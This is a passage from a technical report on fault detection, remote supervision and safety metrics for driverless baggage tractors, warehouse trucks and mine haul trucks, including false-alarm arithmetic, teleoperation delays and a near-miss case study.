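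The brakes have lost a fifth of their force. No heartbeat or range check would detect this, because the reduced deceleration of 0.8 m/s² is still plausible. But the truck now needs 3.3 m to stop from 2 m/s, which is more than its 3.0 m detection zone.

*Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes another driverless race car, which has two limits for each residual. Crossing the lower limit puts the car into a degraded mode, and crossing the higher one can trigger an emergency stop. For the truck, a site might choose 0.1 m/s² for a warning and 0.5 m/s² for a stop. With those limits, the worn brake would cause a warning.

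The expected deceleration has to allow for the conditions. On a 2% downhill slope, gravity reduces deceleration by 0.2 m/s², so a healthy brake also measures 0.8 m/s². A monitor that ignores slope will report healthy brakes as faulty on downhill ramps, unless someone loosens the limit so far that it misses real faults. The truck can get the slope from its map or an inertial sensor. Load and wet floors need similar corrections, and wet floors are the hardest to correct for because few trucks can measure them.

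Measurements from single stops are also noisy. Suppose that after these corrections the measurement still varies with a standard deviation of 0.15 m/s². A healthy brake would then exceed the 0.1 limit on one stop in four. If the truck averages the measurement over 20 stops, the standard deviation falls to 0.15/√20 = 0.034, and a healthy brake exceeds the limit about once in 700 averages. The worn brake, with a true residual of 0.2, would go undetected equally rarely. Averaging suits gradual wear, but if a brake line bursts, the truck has to act on the higher limit during that stop.

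A good speed controller can hide the wear completely. Most stops in a warehouse are gentle, perhaps 0.5 m/s². If a worn brake slows the truck too little, the controller brakes harder until the truck slows as planned, and the residual stays near zero. The wear still shows as a higher brake command. If force is proportional to command, a healthy brake needs 50% of full command for this stop and the worn one needs 62.5%. A monitor should therefore compare deceleration with the brake command or pressure as well as with the planned deceleration.

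*Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025), on heavy wheeled robots, gives a simple model that covers both weak and stuck actuators:

actual signal = (1 − ε) × commanded signal + ε × fault value

Here ε runs from 0 for a healthy actuator to 1 for one that does not respond to commands. The worn brake has ε = 0.2 and a fault value of zero. A stuck steering valve has ε = 1, and its fault value is the position where it stuck.

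In the model, a stuck actuator can go unnoticed because the residual is zero while the command equals the fault value. If the steering sticks straight ahead on a straight road, the residual stays at zero until the first bend. A tractor can detect this fault earlier by turning its wheels slightly left and right before it sets off. While moving, it can also compare its measured rate of turn with the rate expected from its speed and steering angle, which catches a bent linkage that the steering sensor alone would miss.

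After a monitor detects a weak actuator, the vehicle still has to determine what it can safely do. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting whether a vehicle with degraded or failed actuators can stay close enough to its planned path. The method's statistical guarantee is meant to hold within different conditions as well as on average, because a predictor that is right 95% of the time overall could still be wrong in most cases with a failed actuator if those cases are rare in the data.

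Some designs use a fixed policy instead. The baseline policy for road vehicles in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) lets a vehicle keep driving in a degraded mode when a camera, lidar or radar is faulty, dirty or misaligned. After a steering or braking failure, or when network delay is excessive, the vehicle may only manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition. This distinction is reasonable for a car with overlapping sensors, but a tractor with one forward lidar should stop when it loses that lidar.

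### Dead, degraded or misread

Control room staff need to know whether a sensor has failed, is working badly, or is working well while the software misinterprets its data. A technician can replace a dead lidar or clean a dirty one, but neither repair will help if the software doesn't recognise a person lying down.

| Condition | Example | Checks that should catch it | Checks that will probably miss it |
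|---|---|---|---|
| Dead sensor | Lidar loses power | Heartbeat, message timing | Daily inspection, if it happens mid-shift |
| Frozen sensor | Camera repeats its last image | Timestamps, frame numbers, image comparison | Heartbeat, range check |
| Dirty sensor | Film on a lidar cover | Strength and number of returns, comparison with other vehicles | Heartbeat, range check |
| Sensor in heavy rain | Weak lidar returns, false points | Strength of returns, weather data | Heartbeat, self-test |
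| Misaligned sensor | Camera turned by one degree | Camera–lidar alignment, surveyed landmarks | Heartbeat, self-test |
| Weak actuator | Brake delivers 0.8 instead of 1.0 m/s² | Residual, brake command needed for a normal stop | Heartbeat, range check |
| Healthy sensor, misread data | Person lying on the road | Disagreement between detection programs, anomaly monitor | Every check on hardware |

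Dirt on a camera is difficult to measure because its position matters as well as its amount. A splash in the top corner of an image may cover only sky, while a smaller one in the middle may hide a mechanic. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) points out that people who label training images disagree about how severe the same dirt is, so their disagreement carries over into software trained on those labels. For a fixed route, it may be easier to check whether the camera can still see particular objects that are always there.

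Rain and fog weaken lidar returns much as a dirty cover does. In the fog model that Possenti and colleagues use in their toolkit, a return from distance r keeps a fraction e^(−2σr) of its strength, where σ is 3.912 divided by the visibility. At 100 m visibility, a return from 20 m away keeps about a fifth of its strength. The tractor may be unable to distinguish fog from grease on its own, but it should slow down in either case.

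Misread data is the hardest to detect because the vehicle has no correct answer to compare it with. Schubert and colleagues give the example of a missed pedestrian at a crossing. No vehicle can directly measure how often it misses people, so engineers use indirect signs. They can run several versions of the detection software and see how much the results differ, or track the light, weather and speed conditions known to make detection worse. These signs are useful warnings, but versions trained on the same images of standing adults may all confidently miss a mechanic lying under a cart.

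### On board or across the fleet

A check must run on the vehicle if its result could be needed within a second or two, or if the data link could fail at the same moment as the component. These checks include heartbeats, timing and range checks, and checks for sudden large residuals or disagreement about an object in the vehicle's path.

Data volume is another reason to run these checks on board. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 426 GB per kilometre for a Waymo robotaxi at 24 km/h, or about 2.8 GB a second. A baggage tractor with fewer sensors produces less, but 24 of them could still overload an airport's wireless network if they all sent raw data. They can instead send summaries, such as the average strength of lidar returns in each direction once a minute.

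Fleet analysis is better for detecting slow changes and comparing tractors. If one tractor's lidar returns from the terminal wall are weak, its cover is probably dirty, but weak returns on all 24 suggest the weather is the cause. If every tractor loses satellite signals at the same gate, the cause is the gate. If brake residuals rise only on tractors with a new software version, engineers should check the software before ordering brake pads.

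Trends also give the workshop time to plan repairs. If a truck's braking deceleration has fallen from 1.0 to 0.8 m/s² over 60 days, it will reach 0.7 m/s² in another 30 if wear continues at the same rate. A technician can replace the pads on a quiet night, long before the on-board monitor would stop the truck in an aisle. Wear may accelerate, though, so the on-board limit has to stay in place.

### What the recorder keeps and what technicians inspect

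Both kinds of analysis depend on what the vehicle stores. CAAS sets out a minimum list for the data recorder on an airside vehicle:

- date, time, latitude and longitude, speed and weather
- whether the vehicle is in manual, autonomous or teleoperation mode, or a mixture
- overrides by an onboard or remote driver, and their type
- intervention commands and remote-control commands
- steering, braking, acceleration and force of impact, from the vehicle's sensors
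- video from front and rear cameras, and from an inward-facing camera where there is one
- commands to lamps and indicators, and use of the ignition where relevant
- network delay and available bandwidth
- faults and alarms

The vehicle should also keep data from 90 seconds before an incident to 30 seconds after it. These data include what the sensors perceived around the vehicle, how the vehicle responded, and video and sound from inside that show what the operator did. The vehicle has to record continuously because nobody knows in advance when an incident will happen. If the recorder runs out of space, the vehicle should come to a safe stop.

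A 90-second recording covers 375 m of travel for a tractor moving at 15 km/h. It should show a worker walking out from behind a loader, and probably the tractor's last few junctions. It can't show that a brake has been weakening for two months, so investigators also need the ordinary log. A near miss that nobody reports as an incident may leave no perception data. Sites can fix this cheaply by having hard braking trigger the same recording.

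The minimum list includes commands to the lamps but only sensor readings for steering and braking, so an engineer cannot calculate residuals for those two systems. Without the brake commands, for example, an engineer can see that the tractor slowed at 0.8 m/s² but not whether the software had requested 1.0. An operator should add the steering and braking commands, along with the software version and the load, which the list also omits.

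Some faults are easier for a person to find. CAAS gives 13 examples of checks for technicians to make each day before a vehicle enters service. They cover:

- the data recorder, lidar, cameras, navigation and other sensors
- the autonomous control system
- warnings on the autonomous driving terminal
- warnings on the instrument panel
- lamps and indicators
- brakes
- steering
- tyre pressure and condition
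- the horn, if there is one
- leaks
- the position of mirrors or cameras
- clean headlamps, rear lamps and windows
- fuel or battery level

Most of these checks take a minute or less, and several, such as those for leaks and tyre condition, are for things that may have no sensor. The cleaning item mentions lamps and windows but not lidar covers or camera lenses, which matter more on a vehicle with no driver. A technician might clean them anyway during the sensor check, but it would be better to list them. "Verify that the braking system is functioning properly" leaves room for judgement. A site could replace it with a full-brake stop on the same dry, level patch each morning and record the deceleration, so that the truck with 0.8 m/s² would fail before its first job.

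During periodic maintenance, technicians confirm that sensors are firmly attached, test power and signal connections, and recalibrate the position and angle of each sensor. They also test the electronic controls for driving, steering and braking, the function that lets a person take over, and the switch to a minimal risk manoeuvre. Regular tests are important for the last two because a vehicle may go months without using them, and a fault would stay hidden until someone needs them. The developer sets the maintenance intervals and the service life of parts that wear out.

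### Recent experiments

Aslam and colleagues at Clausthal University of Technology tested monitors for misread data on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. One monitor compares what a camera-based AI model and a lidar-based one detect inside a "Safe Zone", an area that depends on the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. The researchers put a box in the road with a picture of a car on it. The camera model classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar model found no vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor raised an alarm and triggered an emergency stop.

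The other monitor detects scenes unlike the AI model's training data. It flagged a person lying on the road, and the car made an emergency stop and saved the data. After the researchers retrained the model on this data, it recognised the person and the monitor raised no alert.

These demonstrations are encouraging because hardware checks can't do this, but they covered only two staged scenes with one car. Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors separately, did not test the planned switch to a simpler, non-AI detection system, and gave no rates for missed hazards or false alarms. The design relies on a majority of models agreeing, but there is no majority when two models disagree, so the car could only stop. The retraining test provides little evidence about other people in other positions, because the model had learned from its earlier encounter with the same kind of scene. All the sensors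 were working, so the test provides no evidence about broken or dirty ones.

*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) tested whether a small computer can check many rules fast enough. Its software expresses rules about signals over time in a formal language and calculates the margin by which each is met or missed. For the truck, a rule might require a deceleration of at least 0.9 m/s² within half a second of a full-brake command. A measured 0.8 would give a margin of −0.1, which is a violation. Rules can also involve probabilities. In a simulated drive, the software flagged a busy junction where the car was within its lane limits but its estimated chance of avoiding a collision over the next ten seconds had dropped to 94%, below the required 99%.

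For the road test, the software ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer that costs about $55, in an autonomous vehicle. It checked 60 rules 85 times a second during a 120-minute, 87 km drive on public roads and flagged 23 violations. Each round of checks had to finish within 11.76 milliseconds, and the slowest of the 612,000 rounds took 11.09 milliseconds.

This shows that cheap hardware can do the calculations, although at the slowest rate it would have had time for only about three more rules of average running time. Meeting the deadlines does not show that the monitor's limits were well chosen. The researchers did not introduce any faults during the drive, and they did not report how many real problems the software missed or how many of the 23 violations were false alarms.

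Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, monitored the server programs behind a driverless vehicle service rather than the vehicles themselves. Their testbed at the University of Stuttgart has four small driverless vehicles that perform automated valet parking. They measured the processor and memory use of the service's seven server programs every second, and an AI agent picked the most suitable of seven anomaly detectors for each program.

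The system caught 68% of the anomalies that the researchers introduced, and 71% of its alarms were correct. The best single detector, when applied to every program, caught 60%, but only 6% of its alarms were correct. The researchers then installed a real software update, which changed the normal behaviour, and the system raised a drift alarm after about ten minutes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught and the share of alarms that were correct, had fallen from 0.69 to 0.52. Retraining raised it to 0.65.

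The experiment did not test whether faulty sensors, brakes or steering could be detected on the four vehicles. It covered only one update, and the researchers used the known correct answers in place of a human operator's feedback. It is still relevant to a control room because the servers can fail too. One of the seven programs collected the vehicles' heartbeats, and if a program like that stalls, a fleet in trouble may appear to have no problems.

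### How many alarms are real?

Every check sometimes raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose a fleet of 24 vehicles works 20 hours a day, which makes 480 vehicle-hours. Each vehicle runs 20 checks, and each check gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours:

20 × 480 / 1,000 = 9.6 false alarms a day

If the fleet has one real fault every two days and the checks catch all of them, there are 0.5 real alarms a day. The share of alarms that are real is

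0.5 / (0.5 + 9.6) ≈ 5%

Each check makes only one mistake in six weeks of continuous running, but real faults are so rare that 19 out of 20 alarms are false.

At ten alarms a day, an operator on an eight-hour shift would see about three false alarms, and a real one every sixth shift. This is not much work, but after a few weeks the operator may start clearing alarms without looking, because nearly all of them are false.

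The next table shows how the share changes with different assumptions.

| Checks | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 checks, one false alarm per 1,000 hours | 9.6 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 40 such checks that find no additional faults | 19.2 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 20 checks, one false alarm per 10,000 hours | 0.96 | 0.5 | 34% |
| The same, but the stricter limits miss a fifth of faults | 0.96 | 0.4 | 29% |
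| 20 checks, one false alarm per 19,200 hours | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

Adding checks that duplicate existing ones can make monitoring worse. Stricter limits help a lot, but in the fourth row one real fault in the fleet goes undetected every ten days. That may be acceptable for a weak battery, which the daily inspection will probably find, but not for brakes.

A better method is to require agreement between checks whose false alarms have different causes. If a brake residual and a low-pressure warning each give one false alarm per 1,000 hours, independently, the two false alarms will occur within an hour of each other about once in 500,000 vehicle-hours. For this fleet, that is roughly once in three years. The control room could treat the pair as urgent and refer a warning that occurs alone to the workshop, where a technician can look at it that evening. The same reasoning does not apply to two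 lidar checks that both react to rain, because rain can trigger both at once.

Rain also makes the daily average misleading. A cloudburst can trigger lidar warnings on all 24 tractors within a minute, and a genuine brake alarm may arrive among them. The screen should group the lidar warnings into one line with a count, and keep brake and steering alarms separate.

The operator would get far more alarms if every broken rule triggered one. At the rate of Quansah and Bonnah's 23 violations in two hours, 480 vehicle-hours a day would produce about 5,500 alarms. Most violations should go into a log that engineers review for patterns, and the log can also supply safety indicators.

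False alarms can make a monitor less reliable if it is retrained on operators' responses. In the Stuttgart design, retraining treats an alarm as false unless a person has confirmed it. This default is meant to reduce nuisance alarms, and it works if someone examines each alarm. But a busy operator who clears a genuine brake warning without confirming it would train the system not to raise the next one.

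## What can a remote operator do when something goes wrong?

A remote operator can help only with hazards that last longer than it takes for video to reach the control room, the operator to interpret it, and a command to travel back. The vehicle may be moving during this time.

### How far the vehicle travels before it brakes

Suppose a baggage tractor is moving at 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s, when a worker steps out in front of it. The video reaches the control room 0.3 s late, the operator takes 1.5 s to react and press the stop button, and the command takes 0.1 s to reach the tractor. Before the brakes act, the tractor covers

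5.56 × (0.3 + 1.5 + 0.1) = 10.6 m

At the deceleration of 2 m/s² assumed earlier, the tractor needs another 7.7 m to stop. If its own sensors had triggered the brakes after half a second, it would have stopped in 10.5 m, at the point where the remotely braked tractor only begins to slow down.

The network delays in this example are realistic. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports answers from seven American developers of driverless road vehicles to questions about their remote staff. Among those that gave figures, average one-way delays ranged from 100 ms to at least 300 ms. Motional reported 300 ms from the vehicle to the operator and 80 ms in the other direction. May Mobility's worst case was 500 ms. The reaction time of 1.5 s is an assumption that suits an operator already looking at the right screen.

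| Who triggers the brakes | Delay | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tractor | 0.5 s | 2.8 m | 10.5 m |
| Remote operator with a perfect network | 1.5 s | 8.3 m | 16.0 m |
| Remote operator in the example | 1.9 s | 10.6 m | 18.3 m |
| The same, with 0.5 s of network delay each way | 2.5 s | 13.9 m | 21.6 m |
| Operator in the example, after 5 s on another screen | 6.9 s | 38.3 m | 46.0 m |

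A better network can remove only 2.2 m of the 10.6 m. The senator's office criticises Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, because its overseas assistants have a one-way delay of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for those in the United States. At 20 km/h, that difference adds about half a metre of travel for each one-way transmission. An operator who is busy with another vehicle adds far more distance.

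The vehicle therefore has to handle imminent collisions itself. Remote driving becomes more practical at very low speed. At 3 km/h, a vehicle travels only 1.6 m in the same 1.9 s, so an operator could plausibly move a stranded tractor out of the way at walking pace, if the site allows it and the cameras show the whole path. Tesla lets its remote staff drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), at which a vehicle would travel 8.5 m before braking.

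### Hazards that leave enough time

| Event | Typical time available | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| A worker steps into the tractor's path | A second or two | Almost nothing until it has stopped, then call for help and hold other vehicles |
| The tractor leaves its route | Seconds to a minute | Stop it and warn airport operations |
| It stops where an aircraft needs to pass | Often a minute or more | Tell the people directing the aircraft and send a driver |
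| A suitcase blocks the lane | Minutes | Check the cameras, then send someone to move it or tell the tractor to proceed |
| Fire crews need the road | Minutes | Hold tractors elsewhere and clear the route |

These times are approximate, and the time available can vary for the same type of event. A tractor that makes a wrong turn 200 m from a taxiway takes 36 s to reach it at 20 km/h, which is enough time for an alert operator to respond. If the tractor makes the wrong turn 15 m away, the operator in the example is too late.

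A blocked route can be dangerous even though the tractor is standing still, because the operator's command sets it moving again and the operator's picture may be out of date by then. An operator who spends 20 s studying a lane blocked by a suitcase and then sends "proceed" is assuming that nobody has walked behind the suitcase in the last second or two. This is why the Singapore rule allows the vehicle to carry out a command only after assessing it as safe.

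All seven American companies told the senator's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office counters with a case from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, in which a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. This single case suggests where such checks are weak, though not how often they fail. A vehicle can check whether the space ahead is empty, but it usually asks for help because it can't interpret something, so it has little to check the answer against. On an apron, a tractor might ask whether an aircraft is about to push back. If the operator wrongly answers no, the lane may well be clear at that moment, so checking it might not reveal the mistake.

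### When the link fails

When communication is lost, the operator can no longer see what the vehicle is doing or stop it remotely, so the site has to settle the procedure in advance. The FAA includes a lost-link and recovery procedure in its checklist for airports. It also wants the supplier to train airport staff in how the vehicle behaves when the link is lost, before it operates there. CAAS asks for contingency plans that cover communication failures, a failed control centre and an absent remote operator, and the airport should review them before a trial begins.

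The vehicle and the control centre must each detect a lost link, since neither can signal the other. If the tractor waits one second before treating the link as lost, it travels 5.6 m in that second and another 7.7 m while braking. It stops about 13 m beyond the place where the link failed, but the control room's map will show it further back.

If an airside vehicle in Singapore malfunctions, it should be able to stop automatically and safely in a parking area or along the kerb. It has to choose the place using its own map and sensors, because it can't get help from the remote operator. Where it can't reach the kerb, the people running the site have to decide beforehand whether it should stop in the lane or drive on for another 50 m without a link.

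**Notification.** Under the FAA checklist, the vehicle's operator immediately tells airport operations about a malfunction, a lost link or a departure from the planned course. The control tower, fire crews and tenants need to be told immediately about an emergency, such as a vehicle straying into the movement area. These calls should not depend on the network that has just failed.

A stopped vehicle may only be waiting to move again. If the link is down, the control room can't lock the vehicle or confirm that it is locked, so technicians need a way to isolate the drive at the vehicle, preferably with a switch they can reach without standing in its path.

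CAAS wants airside staff to be able to tell from standard indications whether a vehicle is in autonomous, manual or failure mode. Before anyone approaches the vehicle, the recovery crew should radio the indicated mode to the control room and wait for confirmation. If the control room reports a different mode, or nobody can see the light, the crew should treat the vehicle as live.

A vehicle should not restart just because its link has returned. Someone at the vehicle should first confirm that everybody is clear, and the operator should check that the old task still makes sense. The control room should then release one vehicle at a time, because an operator can't check six sets of cameras at once. This takes a few minutes longer than releasing the whole group with one command.

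### Two trucks that still had their link

The communications trailer failure mentioned earlier, at a Western Australian mine, led to a near miss during the securing and approach steps, according to WorkSafe WA's Incident Report 286.

When wireless coverage shrank and the two driverless haul trucks stopped, staff believed that both crewed and driverless vehicles had lost communications and that none of the driverless trucks could resume by itself. The mine sent two operators to recover the trucks manually, and staff were told to deactivate the vehicles in the area.

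The two trucks still had their link, contrary to what had been believed. They had stopped because nearby vehicles had lost theirs, and the system had projected a protected zone, or "safety bubble", around those vehicles that held the trucks in place. The trucks were in exception mode, which made them unsafe to approach because they could return to autonomous driving as soon as the reason for the hold disappeared. Someone should have put them in suspended mode before the recovery.

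The two operators were close to the trucks and moving to board when somebody deactivated the last vehicle that had lost communications, which removed its bubble. Both trucks resumed their last command, sounded two blasts of the horn and drove forward. One operator got into a cab and took control, while the other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

A truck in exception mode and a truck in suspended mode both look parked to someone standing beside them. The status lights showed the difference, but the operators did not observe them, and WorkSafe WA also found a lack of understanding of what the trucks do in each mode. Earlier communication problems may have made the operators less wary, much as false alarms do in a control room. More training would help, but a better design would help more, such as replacing the label "exception" with "Stopped, will move when clear".

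Before sending anyone out, a supervisor could have tested the control room's belief that the trucks had lost their link by asking for the time of each truck's last message. If the link had been lost, the trucks' data should have gone stale. Since it hadn't been, the system should still have been receiving their position and mode.

Deactivating the light vehicles probably seemed like routine cleanup, and neither truck needed a command to start moving. According to WorkSafe WA, one contributory cause was that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls. The bubble was such a control, and at the time it was the only thing keeping the trucks still. A safer system would show which trucks a deactivation will release and block it until each one is either suspended or confirmed clear of people. Banning deactivation altogether would not work, because staff need a way to remove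 vehicles that have left the site or broken down.

The remaining safeguards were weak. The trucks did not detect a person about to board, and the communications network had limited redundancy. The horn worked, but two people still had to rely on their own reactions to get clear of moving haul trucks.

The usual commissioning test, in which someone cuts a vehicle's link and checks that it stops, would have passed here without revealing the problem. A site should also cut the link of a neighbouring vehicle, see which others stop, and then restore or deactivate the neighbour and see which of them start moving. Nobody should stand near the vehicles during this test.

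### Where the supervisor has to be

The FAA wants a human monitor in or near the vehicle when it operates around moving aircraft or anyone outside the test. The monitor needs an airport badge with driving privileges and should be able to take control at any time. The monitor should always be able to activate a stop mechanism, and a second one at a control station is optional.

A footnote in the same bulletin also counts regular daily work as testing if a human operator can still regain "instantaneous control". No remote operator can literally do that because of the delays described above. A monitor near the vehicle still needs time to react but avoids the network delay, and can hear a shout or see a worker's feet under a cart. Nobody can walk beside a tractor for long at 15 km/h, so "near" will often mean riding in it or following in another vehicle, which uses up most of the labour the airport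 hoped to save. The rule is defensible as an interim measure while the FAA studies the subject. The bulletin leaves room for unsupervised operation after the airport and the vehicle's operator have thoroughly evaluated it.

Changi Airport runs two baggage tractors with no one on board. Operators monitor them through alerts and are not allowed to steer them remotely, according to Particle.news' *Changi Airport Rolls Out First Fully Driverless Baggage Tractors in Live Operations*, a news summary. One operator on duty therefore has at most two tractors to look after. ACI Asia-Pacific reports that a remote operator can step in "immediately", which is a fair description when a tractor is stuck behind a suitcase but not when it is about to hit someone. The steering ban is sensible because it leaves the tractor's own software in charge of every movement, though it means sending a driver whenever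 the software can't find a way out.

Under Framework 2, CAAS does not limit how many vehicles a remote operator may monitor and control if the operator demonstrates consistently safe and effective management of all the vehicles on trial. A fixed limit would be easier to enforce, but it would treat a tractor that needs help once a month like one that needs it every hour. However, managing six tractors in a trial does not show that an operator can manage 24. CAAS partly addresses this by telling airports to consider changes in the number of vehicles when they decide how often to repeat the operators' practical tests. An airport could go further and require a retest before every increase.

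Britain's code of practice for road trials allows a trial without a safety driver on board if the remote operator can have the same level of oversight as a driver in the vehicle. Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, found it unclear how a company would demonstrate this. The delay in remote operation makes it close to impossible to demonstrate for emergency braking at any normal speed.

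### How many vehicles can one person look after?

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). At that ratio, one operator could look after all 24 tractors planned for Changi, whereas a ratio of one operator to two tractors would require 12 operators on every shift. Neither ratio is very informative without data on how often the vehicles request help, which all seven companies refused to give the senator's office.

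If a site does know the rate, it can borrow a method from call centres. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes the use of the Erlang C formula, which gives the chance that a caller has to wait. Let A be the average number of requests in progress, c the number of operators and h the average handling time. Then

P(wait) = X / (S + X), where X = (A^c / c!) × c / (c − A)

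and S is the sum of A^k / k! for k from 0 to c − 1. The average wait is P(wait) × h / (c − A).

If each of 24 tractors needs help once every four hours and each request takes five minutes, there are six requests an hour, so A = 6 × 5/60 = 0.5. The last column of the table instead covers the case where all 24 stop at the same moment.

| Operators | Chance that a request waits | Average wait | Time to clear 24 simultaneous stops |
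|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 2 | 10% | 20 seconds | 60 minutes |
| 3 | 1.5% | 2 seconds | 40 minutes |

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, so two operators would be too few if a shared cause, such as a cloudburst or a failed radio mast, stopped the whole fleet. The 2024 paper shows the same problem on a national scale. Goodall had earlier estimated that supporting all driving in the United States would take 19,072 remote operators if each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. If an emergency left 147,000 vehicles needing help at once, each operator would have nearly eight waiting, and at five minutes each the last would wait more than half an hour.

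An airport can't keep 24 operators on duty for an occasional cloudburst, but it can rank the stopped tractors so that one blocking an aircraft gets attention before one parked at the kerb. It can also keep a few staff on the apron who can drive the tractors away.

A person can watch many more vehicles than they can direct. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a study of drones with expert participants, one experienced operator could supervise the health and status of up to 15 aircraft, but could control the missions and payloads of no more than three. Better displays and decision aids improved performance but did not change the most common number. A tractor is easier in one respect, because it can usually stop and wait, while a drone has to stay in the air. The apron has more people on it, though, so the gap between 15 and three is more useful to an airport than either number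 as a target.

Because of that gap, some control-centre designs split the job. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), a fleet manager watches many vehicles and passes any problems to remote operators, who each deal with one vehicle at a time. Somebody can then keep watching the other 23 tractors while a colleague assesses a suitcase. A person working the night shift alone can't split the job this way. Every small site should work out how many extra operators it needs while one vehicle has somebody's full attention, a question that *Introducing ROADS* (2025), on remote control at road works, repeats from earlier research.

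### Too much work, and too little

An experiment in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) gives some support for handling one request at a time. As participants' mental load rose, they rated their own situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening around the vehicle) lower, even in routine tasks they had trained for. The paper suggests that operators should do nothing else while they resolve a request. The effect was small and the scenarios were fairly simple, so the experiment is weak evidence for how operators would perform with a fire on the apron and six stopped tractors.

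The way an alert reaches the operator may matter too. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared visual alerts, haptic alerts, which the operator feels, and a combination of both for people monitoring ground and aerial vehicles under hazard conditions. Haptic alerts, alone or combined with visual ones, raised overall situation awareness more than visual alerts alone and did not increase workload. They are therefore promising for control rooms where the screens are already full.

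However, both measures in that comparison were questionnaires, and a person can feel better informed without stopping a vehicle any sooner. Workload also rose and fell with the demands of the situation, but this is not very surprising because the awareness questionnaire itself asks how demanding the situation is. A site that wants to try vibrating wristbands or seats should time operators' responses as well as ask how they feel.

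Most of this research is about operator overload, but the operator of a small fleet has too little to do. If Changi's two tractors each needed help every four hours, an operator would handle four requests in an eight-hour shift, about 20 minutes of work. The review *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* warns that a shift with few requests may reduce vigilance. If so, the 1.5 s reaction time is least likely to hold after a long period without requests.

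Giving that operator more tractors to monitor could even help, up to a point. Other remedies include useful secondary work that the operator can drop at once, shorter turns at the screen, and the alertness checks and planned rest that CAAS recommends for both remote operators and safety drivers. CAAS also wants practical tests to cover concentration and to take place after a long break from operating the vehicle. Airports could run some of these tests unannounced in the last hour of a quiet night shift, with three tractors stopping at once and one blocking an aircraft.

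## Which performance metrics say something about safety?

A control room that stores telemetry can report hundreds of figures a month, and most fall into four groups. Harm figures cover collisions and injuries. Precursor figures cover events that could have ended in harm, such as near misses. Safeguard figures show how well the brakes, sensors, data link and other safeguards still work. Productivity figures show how much work the fleet did.

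| Group | Metric | Numerator | Denominator | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Collisions | Contacts with any person, vehicle or object | 1,000 km | Staff don't report scrapes |
| Harm | Injuries | People hurt | Hours worked by everyone on site | Counts are tiny, so one injury can double the rate |
| Precursor | Near misses | Reports | Vehicle-hours | Willingness to report |
| Precursor | Hard braking | Stops above a set deceleration | 1,000 km | The chosen limit, braking for puddles |
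| Precursor | Route departures | Departures beyond a set tolerance | 1,000 km | Position errors in the log |
| Precursor | Safety-relevant interventions | Interventions that reviewers judge necessary | 1,000 km | Lenient reviewers, inattentive operators |
| Control | Detection range | Test runs with detection at the required distance | All test runs | The same easy target every time |
| Control | Braking margin | Brake tests with too little margin | All brake tests | Tests only on dry floors |
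| Control | Link loss | Seconds without a link | Seconds in service | An average over the whole route |
| Control | Overdue calibration | Vehicles past their due date | Vehicles in service | Somebody moves the due date |
| Productivity | Uptime | Hours available for work | Scheduled hours | Vehicles that run with known faults |
| Productivity | Trips | Trips completed | Trips scheduled | Dispatchers cancel difficult trips beforehand |
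| Productivity | Tonnes | Tonnes moved | Shift hours | Overloading |

Braking margin is the distance at which a vehicle detects a person minus the distance it needs to stop. A warehouse truck with a 3.0 m detection zone and a 2.8 m stopping distance has a margin of 0.2 m.

A site should record link loss by location, because an average can hide where a problem occurs. A link that works 99.9% of the time is down for 72 seconds in a 20-hour day. Those seconds matter far more if they all fall at the one junction where tractors cross the path of aircraft than if they are spread around the route.

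Precursor counts depend most on how the events are defined. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* lists several definitions that researchers have used for near-crashes on roads. One requires a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² together with sharp sideways acceleration. Another needs only one of several triggers, including braking harder than 0.4 m/s², so it would count an ordinary warehouse stop at 0.5 m/s² as a near-crash. Sites need to check each other's thresholds before they can compare counts.

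### Why high uptime can accompany poor safety

If rain triggers lidar warnings that stop a tractor for half an hour in a 20-hour day, its uptime is 97.5%. If a technician loosens the warning limit, uptime rises to 100%, but the tractor now drives through the rain with a sensor it can't rely on. Skipping a two-hour calibration also raises uptime. The extra hours in service also increase exposure to hazards.

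Low uptime doesn't prove that a vehicle is operating cautiously either. A tractor that keeps breaking down on the apron brings recovery crews out among the aircraft. Those crews are in danger if the vehicle moves unexpectedly, as the two haul trucks did when they drove off during a recovery.

Availability is a safety metric when the item being measured is a safeguard. CAAS's *Safety Performance Indicators and Target Monitoring* (2023), a circular for all airport operators in Singapore, lists the availability of airfield lighting among the minimum data an airport should track. A site could also track the availability of the data link, the emergency stops and each tractor's forward lidar.

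### When operators intervene less

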